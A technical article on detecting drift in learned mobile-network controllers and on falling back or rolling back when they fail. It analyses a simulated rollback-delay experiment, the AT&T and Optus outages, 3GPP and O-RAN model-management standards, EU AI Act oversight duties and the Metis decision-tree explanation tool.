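The design follows a model for "zero-touch" network management from ETSI, a European standards body. When the index indicates drift, a program called the decision engine lets a rule-based policy override the controller. The engine then starts retraining on a mixture of reference data and recent samples, monitors whether training has converged, and returns the new controller to the network. According to the paper, all this happens "without human intervention".

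Ameur and colleagues tested only detection. They do not report how well the fallback rule served the three slices or whether retraining restored performance, and they leave more advanced responses to future work.

Returning control to the learned controller is the least developed step. While the fallback rule is running, the state-action score compares the rule's actions with the learned controller's past behaviour, so it may stay high even after the network has returned to normal. The retrained controller will also behave differently from the old one, so the index needs new references before it can be interpreted. Convergence shows only that training has stopped changing the policy. The policy may still be bad, especially if the recent samples come from a short-lived event.

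*OnSlicing* (2021) ties fallback more directly to what customers experience. Its slicing agents switch to a baseline policy according to an SLA threshold, and a stricter threshold makes them switch earlier. This avoids falling back because of statistical changes that harm nobody, but the agents react only as a slice uses up its margin. A drift index could in principle give an earlier warning. *OnSlicing* also notes that learning in a live network can take weeks or months to reach the best policy, so a fallback rule may have to run the slices for a long time.

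An operator could keep the automatic fallback but have a person check a retrained controller before its release, as ING does with its forecasting models. Switching to a known rule is easy to reverse and may have to happen within seconds, because a delayed correction is much less useful. Releasing a retrained controller is less urgent, since the fallback rule is already running.

The design also gives engineers no way to tell the system that an alarm was wrong. With such a feature, an engineer could label an alarm triggered by a football match as a temporary event, keep those hours out of the training data and hand control back to the old controller. The labels would also give operators the record of true and false alarms in a live network that they need to choose a sensible threshold.

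## How delay weakens intervention: a rollback experiment and two outages

A fallback rule protects customers only if it takes over in time. Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, simulated late corrections and measured how much of their benefit remained.

### Four stages of delay

Intervention delay has four stages. During *observation*, the network collects measurements until the fault shows up in them. *Decision* is the time a detector or a person needs to conclude that something is wrong and choose a correction. The *command* then travels to the equipment that runs the controller, and *execution* is the switch itself. The total is

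T = T_observe + T_decide + T_command + T_execute.

Suppose a controller begins to starve a slice just after a KPI report. Reports arrive every 60 seconds, the detector waits for three bad reports in a row, the command takes 0.2 seconds and the switch takes 0.5 seconds, so the correction takes effect after 180.7 seconds. Halving the command time would save a tenth of a second, while sending a report every 10 seconds would save two and a half minutes. Operators therefore need to time each stage separately, because a single handling time, such as the minute or so that Deutsche Telekom reports for RAN Guardian, does not show which stage to speed up.

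How long an operator can delay a correction depends on how fast the fault grows. Kumar describes an intervention window, which opens when a problem becomes detectable and closes when a correction can no longer prevent an SLA violation or greatly reduce it. If a queue overflows two seconds after it starts to build, the window is shorter than two seconds.

### A simulated rollback with late commands

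Kumar, an independent researcher in Dallas, varied only the command stage. The simulator is far simpler than a mobile network. It has one cell and two state variables, one for how far a KPI falls short of its target and one that stands in for interference. The controller outputs a single number. The next state is a linear function of the current state and that number, plus random noise.

Each run tests a new controller, the candidate, that replaces a trusted one. The formula changes when the candidate takes over, so the cell starts to respond differently. A comparable case in a live network would be an operator releasing a retrained controller on the same morning that a new neighboring base station starts up.

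Kumar trained 150 candidate policies with PPO, one of the algorithms Ameur and colleagues used, and deliberately included good and poor ones. Kumar tested each candidate on 20 sequences of random noise, giving 3,000 runs for every combination of strategy and delay. Repeated runs of one policy are not independent evidence about other policies, so Kumar averaged each candidate's 20 runs before comparing strategies, which gives an effective sample size of 150.

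The experiment compares three ways of introducing a candidate. With *hard cutover*, the candidate gets full control and keeps it whatever happens. With *rollback on a KPI threshold*, it gets full control, but the trusted controller returns if the KPI crosses a limit. *Stability-gated blending* mixes the outputs of the two controllers. In its simplest form, the mixture is

a = w · a_new + (1 − w) · a_old,

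where w is the candidate's weight. If the candidate proposes 20 resource blocks, the trusted controller proposes 12 and w is 0.25, the network applies 14.

Blending reduces w when the cell seems to be moving away from normal operation. Kumar judges this by a quadratic "energy", which in a simple version would be the sum of the squared state variables. If the KPI shortfall grows from 0.3 to 0.4 and the interference value from 0.4 to 0.5, the energy rises from 0.25 to 0.41 and the candidate loses influence. A threshold rule with its limit at 0.6 would not yet have acted. The energy check is a rule of thumb, as Kumar acknowledges, and does not guarantee stability.

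Kumar then delayed the corrective commands (the rollback command and any reduction in w) by 0 to 40 control steps. Hard cutover has no corrective commands to delay. The table shows the mean SLA deficit, which is the total shortfall after the change, measured in violation-steps. Lower is better.

| Added delay | Hard cutover | Rollback on a KPI threshold | Gradual blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.02 | 20.53 | 7.57 |
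| 5 steps | 47.02 | 46.29 | 34.97 |
| 10 steps | 47.02 | Close to hard cutover | 41.26 |
| 40 steps | 47.02 | Close to hard cutover | 44.38 |

With no added delay, rollback cut the deficit by 56 percent and blending cut it by 84 percent. Five steps of delay removed 97 percent of rollback's benefit and about 70 percent of blending's. At 40 steps, blending was only 5.6 percent better than leaving the candidate in control.

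The late rollbacks did more damage than the delay alone should have caused. Long after the change, hard cutover still had an average deficit of 1.004. If that is the shortfall per step, five more steps without a correction should have added about five violation-steps, but rollback's deficit rose by almost 26. Kumar does not explain the difference. Perhaps the cell was so far from normal when the trusted controller returned that the controller could not restore it quickly.

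Delay also raised blending's long-run deficit, from 0.250 with no delay to 0.946 at five steps, so the cell was not just recovering later. The experiment delayed only reductions in w. If increases took effect at once, the candidate could regain influence faster than it lost it, and the cell might never settle. With delays of eight steps or more, Kumar's statistical test no longer detected a difference between the long-run deficits of blending and hard cutover, though this does not prove that they are equal.

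Kumar also does not report how the trusted controller would have done if the candidate had never taken over. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell how much of the remaining deficit comes from the candidate and how much from the change in the cell, which would have been difficult for any controller.

### What a control step means in practice

Kumar states explicitly that the control steps have no physical duration, so the experiment cannot show how many milliseconds a network may take to intervene. The order of the strategies and how quickly they lose value could also differ in a real network, where thousands of phones and neighbouring cells affect the outcome.

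The time an engineer has to intervene depends on how long each step lasts. If a step lasted 100 milliseconds, five steps would take half a second, too short for a person to read an alarm, and forty would take four seconds. The simulated version of CaRL, the traffic-steering controller, updated its settings every 15 minutes. Five of its steps would take 75 minutes, and an engineer on duty could well intervene in that time.

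These conversions assume that faults grow as quickly per controller step in a live network as they did in the simulator. An operator could test this assumption in its own digital twin by increasing the delay before rollback until rollback no longer helps.

### AT&T's outage of 22 February 2024

Investigations of two large outages show how long people can take to intervene and what takes up the time. As far as anyone has reported, neither outage involved a learned controller. Both are extreme cases, since regulators rarely investigate faults that engineers fix within minutes.

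On 22 February 2024, the US operator AT&T lost voice and 5G data service nationwide. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, published its findings that July in *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). At 2:42 am Central time, during routine night maintenance, an employee put a misconfigured piece of equipment into service, and other equipment passed the error on. At 2:45 am, an automatic "protect mode" disconnected every device from the network to stop the error from spreading.

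Rolling back the change took close to two hours. The FCC's report does not give separate times for the first alarm, the diagnosis and the decision to roll back, so readers cannot tell which stage was slow. The FCC suggests that a proper test right after installation might have revealed the fault sooner.

The outage continued after AT&T undid the change. AT&T restored the infrastructure of FirstNet, its network for emergency services, by 5:00 am. But phones across the country were trying to register again at the same time, which overloaded the registration systems. Engineers shut off access to congested systems and rebooted some of them. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 pm, but calls were still failing after that. AT&T told the media at 2:10 pm that all customers had service again, but the FCC says the outage lasted more than 12 hours, which puts its end after 2:45 pm.

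More than 10 of those hours came after the rollback. Intervention delay ends when a correction takes effect, so it would leave out most of this outage. An operator that tests a fallback should also measure how long customers take to recover. The outage blocked more than 92 million voice calls, and more than 25,000 emergency calls to 911 failed.

### Optus's outage of 18 September 2025

The record of the outage at the Australian operator Optus is much more detailed. For about 14 hours, customers in several states could not reliably reach Triple Zero, the national emergency number. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* summarises the findings of the independent review that Kerry Schott led for the Optus board, and Optus gave its own timeline to the Australian Senate.

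Nokia, Optus's contractor, was upgrading 18 firewalls and had finished 15 without trouble. For the sixteenth, an Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment as a precaution, although none of the previous six upgrades of that type had involved isolation. Nokia locked the gateway without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls soon switched to other gateways automatically, but emergency calls each needed a new registration, and most of them failed. Of 605 attempts, 84 connected by another route through Optus, 66 went through a rival's network and 455 never connected.

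Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* links four deaths to the outage, while Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* links two. In July 2026, the Australian regulator took Optus to court, alleging that it breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026).

The lock began at 12:17 am, and the first emergency call failed a minute later. At 12:20 am, Nokia opened an incident ticket because of a spike in its monitoring graphs, according to the timeline in EFTM's *Optus grilled by Senators over Triple-Zero outage* (2025). Optus opened its own ticket at 12:47 am after an engineer noticed automated emails about failed calls. Engineers from the two companies discussed the problem in an online chat at 12:53 am but did not investigate further.

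Customers began telling an Optus call centre at 10:13 am that they could not reach Triple Zero, and five had called by 2:11 pm. The staff followed a script about immediate danger and escalated none of the reports. Optus began to test emergency calls only after the South Australian Ambulance Service contacted it, at 1:15 pm according to Optus's timeline and 1:31 pm according to the review's. At 2:20 pm, Optus asked Nokia to undo the change. Nokia started three minutes later and unlocked the gateway at 2:31 pm.

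| Stage | AT&T (Central time) | Optus (Australian Eastern time) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 2:42 am, shutdown at 2:45 am | 12:17 am |
| First alarm | No time given | 12:20 am |
| Recognition as a major incident | No time given | 1:51 pm |
| Decision to undo the change | No time given | 2:20 pm |
| Correction takes effect | After close to two hours | 2:31 pm |
| Service back to normal | After more than 12 hours | 2:34 pm, confirmed by test calls |

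At Optus, the first alarm came after three minutes. The company took another 13 and a half hours, or 95 percent of the intervention delay, to recognise a major incident. It then took 29 minutes to decide to undo the change and 11 more to restore emergency calls. If the engineers had recognised the fault during their chat at 12:53 am and then worked at the same pace, emergency calls would have gone through again by 1:33 am.

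### Why the alarms did not lead to action

Nokia's engineers assumed the alert was a harmless effect of the upgrade. The review calls it "astounding" that people can overlook alerts because work is under way, when that work may have caused a real problem. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on the system-failure blog Surfing Complexity, objects that alerts are often ambiguous. It adds that the review shows little interest in why the engineers' choices made sense to them at the time.

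If the earlier upgrades had also set off harmless alerts, it was reasonable to guess that this one was harmless too, and telling engineers to take more care would not have improved that guess. A test call to Triple Zero would have shown within minutes whether the guess was right. But the emails about failed calls did not identify them as emergency calls, so the engineers had no particular reason to make one.

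Engineers who release a retrained controller face the same ambiguity, because the new policy also changes the KPIs. But the effects of a bad policy are most likely to appear in the first hour. Before the release, engineers could write down which KPIs they expect to change and by how much, then treat any other change as a fault until someone has checked it.

Optus's monitoring also made the failure hard to see because it combined emergency calls from the whole country. Suppose the affected regions normally make 50 of every 1,000 emergency calls, and 75 percent of their calls fail. The national failure rate would rise by less than four percentage points, which could look like normal variation, while a regional chart would show most calls failing. Telstra, whose staff answer Triple Zero calls, did not notice the outage either, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus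 triple zero outage*.

Information Age's *Deadly wrong* reports that Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, told senators the outage was "totally personnel failure" and not a failure of design or controls. That is hard to accept, because monitoring a regional service with a national average was a design choice, and more attentive engineers would still have been watching the wrong measure.

### Automatic fallback on conditions that people set

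In a fast control loop, the equipment that runs the controller should be able to switch to a fixed rule by itself. Even in the 40 minutes that Optus needed after recognising its fault, a controller acting every 100 milliseconds would take 24,000 steps. People should set the conditions for the switch in advance and review it afterwards. For slow controllers, such as those that tilt antennas every few days, a person can still decide whether to switch.

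Kumar gives another reason to keep the fallback local. A remote command may never arrive if the link fails or an attacker blocks it. Encryption and signatures can expose forged commands, but they can't prevent blocking. Kumar therefore proposes that each node keep a fixed rule it can switch to on its own after a timeout or a detected failure.

Some AI functions planned for mobile networks complicate this because they split a model between the phone and the base station. The phone's half compresses measurements of the radio channel, and the base station's half decompresses them. If one half changes version before the other, the base station may decompress the measurements incorrectly. A faster command shortens the mismatch only if it reaches both sides. Kumar suggests that both sides agree on a time for the change and return to a known state if either fails to confirm it.

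When a correction has to come from elsewhere, operators can shorten the command stage by preparing the alternatives early. 3GPP's plans for managing AI models include switching and fallback, but Kumar found no time limit for either. Kumar's proposal borrows from a recent handover procedure, in which the network first sends a phone the details of several candidate cells and later triggers the switch with a very short message. A similar message could select a stored model. It would need its own protection against forgery and replay, because it would bypass the layer that normally protects such commands. Kumar would add it only if measurements showed that the existing path was too slow.

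Setting the conditions means choosing a measurement, a limit, how long the problem must last, which rule takes over and what has to happen before the controller returns. The measurement deserves the most care. When Optus asked Nokia for details of the failed emergency calls, Nokia found none in its data, because the calls had never reached the part of the network that keeps the records. An automatic rule based on those records would have detected no failures and left the gateway locked. Regular test calls from each region would have been a better trigger.

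Some changes can also be set to expire automatically, without any detector. According to TelSoc, the review found that the gateway would have been locked for about six hours if Nokia had done all the work in one night. If the lock had been set to end after six hours unless an engineer renewed it, emergency calls would have been restored at about 6:17 am, more than eight hours earlier than they were. An operator could put a similar time limit on a newly released controller, so that the old policy returns unless someone has checked the first results and confirmed the new one.

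People also make mistakes when they set the conditions for a fallback. Three reviewers at Nokia didn't notice that a step to divert traffic was missing, and at AT&T the required peer review never took place. Operators should therefore test a fallback by triggering it on purpose, first in a digital twin and then in a few cells with little traffic. The review after a real fallback can wait until the next morning, when an engineer can check whether the controller was really failing, how the fixed rule performed and whether the limit needs to change.

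### The cost of needless fallback

The main objection to this design is that falling back also disrupts service, and an automatic system can fall back far too often. In AT&T's outage, the automatic protection stopped the error from spreading but disconnected customers nationwide. The FCC found that proper controls on the neighbouring equipment would have prevented the outage. A fallback for a learned controller should affect as few cells as possible and replace the controller with a working rule instead of switching the service off.

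The Optus outage began when the engineer isolated the firewall as a precaution, which made the missing diversion harmful. An earlier safety measure may have made the outage worse. Optus had cut the time for which a phone keeps trying to place an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10, because some Google phones could not reconnect after a failed call. The change was meant to make phones retry sooner, but it seems to have made them less likely to find another network during the outage, a situation Optus had not considered. Optus has since returned to 600 seconds.

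A stricter trigger causes fewer needless fallbacks but takes longer to act. Suppose a controller acts every 100 milliseconds and 5 percent of readings look bad even when nothing is wrong. If the readings are independent, a trigger that reacts to a single bad reading raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring three bad readings in a row raises the average to about 14 minutes. If each fallback lasts ten minutes, the network still spends around 40 percent of its time on the fixed fallback rule. A controller that carries 10 percent more traffic than that rule would lose about four percentage points of that gain.

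Requiring five bad readings in a row would cut false alarms to about one every four days but delay each genuine fallback by four steps. In Kumar's simulator, a delay of five steps made rollback almost worthless. As with the drift index, long busy periods would make false alarms more frequent than calculated here.

A partial response limits the harm from each mistake. With blending, the system can lower the controller's weight after the first bad reading and restore it if the next few are normal, so a false alarm reduces performance slightly for a second or so. Blending also held up better under delay in Kumar's experiment. It suits settings that can take intermediate values, such as power or capacity shares, but not choices between two scheduling rules or between switching a carrier on and off.

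Operators can also choose different triggers for different services. A slice that carries emergency calls could fall back after one bad reading, since a needless switch does little harm compared with a missed call. A broadband slice could wait for five bad readings.

Returning control to the learned controllers also needs care. AT&T's phones overloaded the registration systems because they all reconnected at once. If hundreds of cells fall back during the same disturbance and their controllers all resume together, the controllers may react to one another's first adjustments and set off the alarms again. An operator could restart them in small groups, beginning with cells that are far apart, and wait for the KPIs to settle before restarting the next group.

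## What 3GPP standards and EU law require

Operators can switch off, roll back or retrain a controller only if the vendor's equipment supports it. In a network with several vendors, these controls also have to work the same way across all the equipment. Standardizing them is largely the job of 3GPP, a partnership of seven standards organizations from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India that publishes mobile-network standards in numbered releases.

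3GPP's work on learned models has two tracks. One covers the radio link between phones and base stations, and the other covers network management, the software operators use to configure and monitor their equipment. EU law may add duties for a few controllers whose failure could endanger people.

### Models on the radio link

For Release 18, 3GPP studied learned models for reporting the state of the radio channel, choosing beams and locating phones. Release 19 turned part of that study into specifications for models that run entirely in the phone or entirely in the network. These specifications cover selecting and activating a model, switching to another, falling back to a conventional method and monitoring performance. Release 20 adds models split between the phone and the network, whose two halves have to change version together.

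Beam prediction shows how these functions work together. At high frequencies, a base station concentrates its signal into narrow beams and must find the one that reaches each phone best. Conventionally, it sends a test signal on every beam in turn, and the phone reports the strongest. With 64 beams, this uses a lot of airtime. A trained model can predict the best of the 64 from measurements of, say, 16.

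If the model runs on the phone, the phone first reports which kinds of prediction it supports and whether its model suits the current conditions. The network activates the function and sends test signals on 16 beams. The phone measures them and reports the beam it predicts to be strongest. From time to time the base station tests all 64 beams so the phone can compare its prediction with the beam that was strongest. If predictions are wrong too often, the network deactivates the function and goes back to testing every beam.

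The standards define the messages for this exchange but leave the accuracy limit to vendors and operators. Suppose a base station runs 50 measurement rounds a second. Measuring all 64 beams in every round takes 3,200 measurements a second, while measuring 16 takes 800, a saving of 75 percent. If one round each second measures all 64 beams as a check, the saving falls to 73.5 percent. A network that evaluates 20 checks at a time would then need 20 seconds to collect them. Ten checks a second would shorten this to two seconds but reduce the saving to 60 percent.

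The limit involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the network falls back if fewer than 14 of the 20 predictions were right. A model whose accuracy has dropped to 60 percent fails this test three times in four, while one that is still 90 percent accurate fails it about once in 420 tests.

Beam prediction is much easier to supervise than capacity sharing, because testing all the beams shows the right answer almost at once. Every base station can still run this test, so it is also an obvious fallback.

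### From training to live use

The management track relies on procedures because it has no such test. ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025) is version 19.3.0 of TS 28.105, 3GPP's main specification for managing learned models. It covers models for tasks such as energy saving, load balancing and handover, and divides a model's life into five steps.

1. **Training** fits the model to data and validates it on examples held back from the same dataset.
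2. **Testing** measures its performance on different data.
3. **Emulation** runs it in an imitation of the network.
4. **Deployment** makes it available to the software that will use it.
5. **Inference** is the live use of the model, in which it turns new data into outputs.

A model that does badly in any of the first three steps goes back for retraining. But emulation is optional, so a vendor can comply with TS 28.105 and still take a model straight from testing to the live network. That would be risky for a tilt controller, because test data cannot show how neighbouring cells will react to its actions.

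Operators can set two thresholds that let software load new models without asking each time. For example, the software might load a new model only if it scored at least 90 percent in testing and the current one has fallen below 80 percent in use. An operator can also list cells or areas in order. The software activates the model in the first one and extends it to the next only if the operator's conditions hold, which limits how many customers a bad model can affect.

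3GPP has since revised TS 28.105. The commit *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19* (ruiyue, 2026) updated the specification's interface file from version 19.4.0 to 19.5.0. It changed a few lines on training requests, processes and reports, but none on monitoring or fallback.

### Who can request retraining

TS 28.105 distinguishes between the producer of a management service, such as a vendor's training software, and its consumer, which may be an operator or another program. Any authorized consumer can request retraining by specifying the model and the expected performance, and may also suggest training data.

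The producer can also start retraining on its own, for instance when performance crosses a threshold the consumer has set. ETSI's text lists input drift as one reason to do so.

The producer (the training software) decides when training starts and may use all, some or none of the data that the consumer suggests. If engineers submit 500 records of cases in which they overrode a tilt controller, the producer may use none of them. Its report lists the consumer data it did use, so the engineers can check whether their records were included.

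Consumers must also be able to give feedback on how well an output met their expectations. This is one of the few places where a standard addresses operator feedback directly, but the specification gives little detail. The report that carries a model's outputs has no field that a consumer can write to, so each vendor has to decide how an engineer's complaint about a single tilt change reaches the people or software that could act on it.

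A consumer can request an update to a model already in use and can set a deadline for the update, which is optional and has no default value. The deadline doesn't cover the time needed to notice a fault or switch off a failing model. As Kumar noted, 3GPP's plans set no time limit for switching or fallback either. An operator that needs a correction within two seconds has to write that limit into its vendor contract and test it.

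### What performance reports contain

After training, the producer must report the model's score on the training data. Reporting the validation score is optional, although that score is more useful because a model can do very well on training examples it has memorized. An operator can still get a score on separate data by requesting a test, since the test report must include one.

In live use, each output comes with a time and a result. Reports can optionally include a performance score, a confidence score and a list of the cells and KPIs that the output could affect. The confidence score runs from 0 to 100, but TS 28.105 does not define how to calculate it, so a score of 80 may mean something quite different from one vendor to another.

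Reports can also cover past outputs. *AI/ML Management*, a presentation on 3GPP's work (Al-Kanani and Yao, 2025), describes a history that records outputs together with conditions such as network load, time and weather. This context, which separate logs often lack, would help engineers find out, for example, that a controller performs badly only during evening peaks.

### Underperforming models and explanations

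3GPP considered further additions in the technical report TR 28.858. An October 2024 draft, 3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning (AI/ML) management Phase 2* (2024), covers underperforming models in live networks and explanations of individual decisions, among other topics. 3GPP had not formally approved the draft, and its cover page rules out using it for implementation. 3GPP later added both topics to TS 28.105, which gave them more weight but did not make them mandatory.

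ETSI's text describes two ways an operator might handle an underperforming model without interrupting service. The operator can deactivate the model and run the network without it (fallback) or return to an earlier model that worked better (rollback). The formal requirements are weaker than this description. They recommend that the management system collect performance data from functions that use models and help operators identify models that may be harming a KPI, but neither recommendation requires a working fallback.

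It can be hard to tell which model caused a problem because several may affect the same KPI. If dropped calls increase after an operator updates both its load-balancing and energy-saving models, engineers cannot tell from the KPI alone which update was responsible. They could roll back one model in half of the affected cells and the other in the rest, then compare the two groups.

An explanation gives the reason a model produced a particular output from a particular input, for instance by naming the inputs that mattered most. Operators could use it to decide whether to deactivate the model or return to an earlier version. The field for explanations is optional free text, with no accompanying measure of how accurately the explanation reflects the model's behavior, so a vendor could enter "high load" for every decision and still comply.

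The draft of TR 28.858 has headings for the latency of a model's predictions and for conflicts during reinforcement learning, but version 19.3.0 of TS 28.105 has no use cases for either. A use case on latency would have been a natural place to discuss how quickly a controller has to respond.

### What is binding

In 3GPP documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. TS 28.105 defines some data fields as mandatory and others as optional, but these labels do not always match the "shall" or "should" wording.

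| What an operator can do | Requirement | Data field |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds that trigger retraining | Shall | Optional |
| Give feedback on an output | Shall | None in the output report |
| Request a confidence score for a decision | Shall | Optional |
| Switch a model's function on or off | Should | Mandatory |
| Set a deadline for an update | Should | Optional |
| Receive an explanation of an output | Should | Optional |
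| Limit the settings that reinforcement learning may try | Should | None in the request for such training |

The off switch is better supported than the word "should" suggests, because the status field is mandatory and consumers can change it. Feedback is a firm requirement, but there is no obvious way to meet it.

A "shall" in a 3GPP standard binds vendors that claim to comply with it, but it does not have the force of law. Operators can demand compliance when they buy equipment, and they have to ask for each optional item by name.

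### O-RAN Alliance requirements

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group behind Open RAN, has its own workflow for learned models. *Understanding O-RAN* describes a rule that bars untrained models from live networks, so even a controller that will keep learning in the network must first be trained offline. The workflow also includes validation before release and continuous monitoring afterwards, so that operators can refine or retrain a model that performs badly.

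The offline training rule protects customers from the worst effects of early exploration. It offers less protection against drift, because a model can pass every offline test and become outdated a month later. Monitoring is meant to catch this, but the workflow does not provide a drift test or alarm threshold that would suit every controller. Without a common O-RAN convention for rollback commands, one vendor's xApp and another's management platform may both support monitoring but implement different responses to an alarm.

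### Do the standards overlook drift in reinforcement learning?

Ameur and colleagues, who designed the composite drift index, argue that existing standards largely overlook drift in controllers trained by reinforcement learning. That claim is too strong for TS 28.105, but they are right about the part that matters most to them.

The specification covers changes in input data, retraining thresholds and the replacement of poorly performing models, for any kind of model. For reinforcement learning specifically, ETSI's text also calls for fallback actions if the learning program behaves unexpectedly, such as switching to a method that does not use reinforcement learning, going back one time step or ending the process. An operator can also state how much network performance may deteriorate during training.

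But this protection covers exploration during training, not a finished policy that no longer fits the network. The call for fallback actions appears only in a use case description, not in any of the eight formal requirements for reinforcement learning. If performance leaves the permitted range, the producer can determine the fallback. An operator that wants a particular rule to take over, such as its old tilt settings, has to arrange this separately.

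The performance measures are a bigger gap. The specification names accuracy, precision, recall and several kinds of average error, and each needs a correct answer for comparison. These measures work for a traffic forecaster but not for a slicing controller, whose logs do not record the correct allocation. TS 28.105 leaves rewards, states and actions to each vendor and does not define a measure of how far a policy's behaviour has changed, which the composite index is partly meant to measure.

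Release 19 also supports reinforcement learning only in offline mode, where the program learns from data collected earlier. In online mode, it learns from its own actions in the network as it takes them. Ericsson's controller in Malaga updated its policy between rounds of live tilt changes, so it seems closer to online mode, which the specification describes but does not yet support. According to Al-Kanani and Yao, 3GPP planned to investigate further management functions for reinforcement learning, among other techniques, in Release 20.

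The standards give operators a process for responding to drift but little help in detecting it in this kind of controller. 3GPP has good reason to wait before standardizing a detector. The composite index has been tested in only one simulated comparison, and a poor test written into a standard could stay in networks for years. 3GPP could still require vendors to report basic information, such as how often a controller chooses each action, and let operators apply their own tests.

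### When the EU AI Act covers a network controller

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. That infrastructure includes public mobile networks, because the Act's introductory recitals refer to a list in a 2022 EU directive that names providers of public communications networks.

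It is less clear when a controller counts as a safety component. Under the Act's general definition, a component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. For critical infrastructure, the recitals describe a narrower category of systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. They give water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as examples. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but do not create duties of their own.

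A controller that tilts antennas to improve download speeds is probably not a safety component, since its purpose is performance. A bad tilt might prevent someone from calling an ambulance, and the second part of the general definition could be read to cover that. But that reading would make almost any software that changes a radio setting a safety component, which is hard to reconcile with the recital. A controller that reserves capacity for emergency calls in an overloaded cell is a much stronger candidate.

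Whether Annex III covers a controller depends on its intended use as well as its technology. The same capacity-sharing software might fall outside Annex III if a vendor sells it to speed up video, but inside if the vendor sells it to protect emergency calls. Most of the controllers described so far, including the tilt products and RAN Guardian, seem to fall outside, though regulators or courts could take a broader view.

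### Human oversight under Article 14

If a controller is high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its outputs. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as when engineers approve recommendations without reading them.

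The Act's human oversight measures have to suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. A person therefore does not have to approve every action of a network controller, and it can be enough for someone to monitor the controller and intervene when necessary. For a fast controller, a plausible design would combine an automatic fallback with a person who can stop the controller, with the fixed rule as the safe state.

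The off switch in TS 28.105 could form part of the stop function, and the specification's optional explanations could help people interpret outputs. But the switch turns off a whole function, so a vendor would probably need to add a way to override single actions, at least for controllers slow enough for a person to intervene. Article 14, like the 3GPP specifications, sets no maximum time for an intervention, though a stop button that takes ten minutes to work would be hard to call effective in a fast control loop.

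### Monitoring after sale under Article 72

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, to monitor its performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must follow a written plan and collect and analyse data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the monitoring must cover interactions with other AI systems. For example, the provider of an emergency-capacity controller might have to examine what happens when an energy-saving model switches off a carrier in the same cell.

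The provider will often depend on the operator for this data. Under a separate article, the operator has to monitor the system in use and tell the provider about risks, so the two need to agree in advance which KPIs, alarms and overrides to share. An operator that develops its own controller and puts it into service would have both sets of duties.

Article 72 does not prescribe a drift test. A provider could combine a fixed reference from the day of validation with regular checks of the relevant safety outcome, such as the share of emergency calls that connect. Average throughput would be a poor measure of safety because it could improve while emergency calls were failing.

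Retraining may also require a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements. The Act requires one after a substantial modification, but for systems that keep learning it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. A provider that expects to retrain every month should therefore specify in advance what may change and which tests each new version must pass. Fully automatic retraining without such limits would be hard to fit within these rules.

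These duties will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, because the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the original date of 2 August 2026. Systems already in use by that date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. An operator could therefore run an older controller outside these rules for years, even though older controllers have had more time to drift.

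## Metis: decision trees as explanations of networking controllers

3GPP's specification for managing learned models has an optional field for explaining an output, but a vendor can put any text in it. A decision tree is easier to check because engineers can give it and the controller the same inputs and compare their actions. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes Metis, an early tool that converts neural networking controllers into trees. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, first posted the work in 2019.

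Metis builds decision trees for controllers that make decisions in one place from local measurements. For software that plans across a whole network, such as a routing program, it instead ranks links by their influence on the result.

### The controllers that Metis converted

The team converted two systems, neither of which controls a RAN. One, Pensieve, chooses the quality of streamed video. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks, four seconds long in these tests, and stores each chunk at six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kbit/s. Before each download, Pensieve picks a bitrate using 25 inputs, such as recent download speeds and the amount of video waiting in the buffer. If the bitrate is too high, the buffer empties and the video stalls. The reward, called quality of experience, is picture quality minus penalties for stalls and abrupt changes in quality.

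The other system, AuTO, schedules traffic in a data centre with two policies. The first has 143 inputs and chooses among 108 actions that set the priority, speed limit and path of each long transfer. The second has 700 inputs and sets numerical thresholds for sorting short transfers into queues.

### Building the tree

Metis starts by running the trained policy and recording each state with the action the policy chose. It then resamples the records so that states in which a wrong action costs a lot appear more often. Let V(s) be the total reward the policy can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) the total if it takes action a first and then continues as usual. The chance of drawing a record is proportional to

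V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions a. This is the loss from the worst possible action. Suppose V is 50 when the buffer is almost empty and the worst bitrate would reduce it to 10. When the buffer is full, V is 60 and the worst bitrate would reduce it to 55. The weights are 40 and 5, so Metis draws the first record eight times as often.

An ordinary tree-fitting program weights all records equally, so it may use most of its branches for common states where the choice hardly matters. Metis resamples the records to favor states where the choice matters more. In the Pensieve tests, resampling improved quality of experience on 73 percent of the network traces, although the median gain was only 1.5 percent.

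Metis then fits a decision tree to the resampled records. It splits the records into two groups on one input, for example at a buffer of eight seconds, so that the actions within each group are more alike, and repeats this for each group. Each branch ends in a leaf, which gives an action. Pensieve's tree had up to 1,000 leaves before Metis pruned the branches that added little accuracy for their complexity.

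### Why the policy's own states are not enough

A tree can match the policy's records closely and still control badly. If it picks the policy's action 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 100 matching decisions in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. After an error, the system may enter a state that is missing from the records because the policy would have avoided it.

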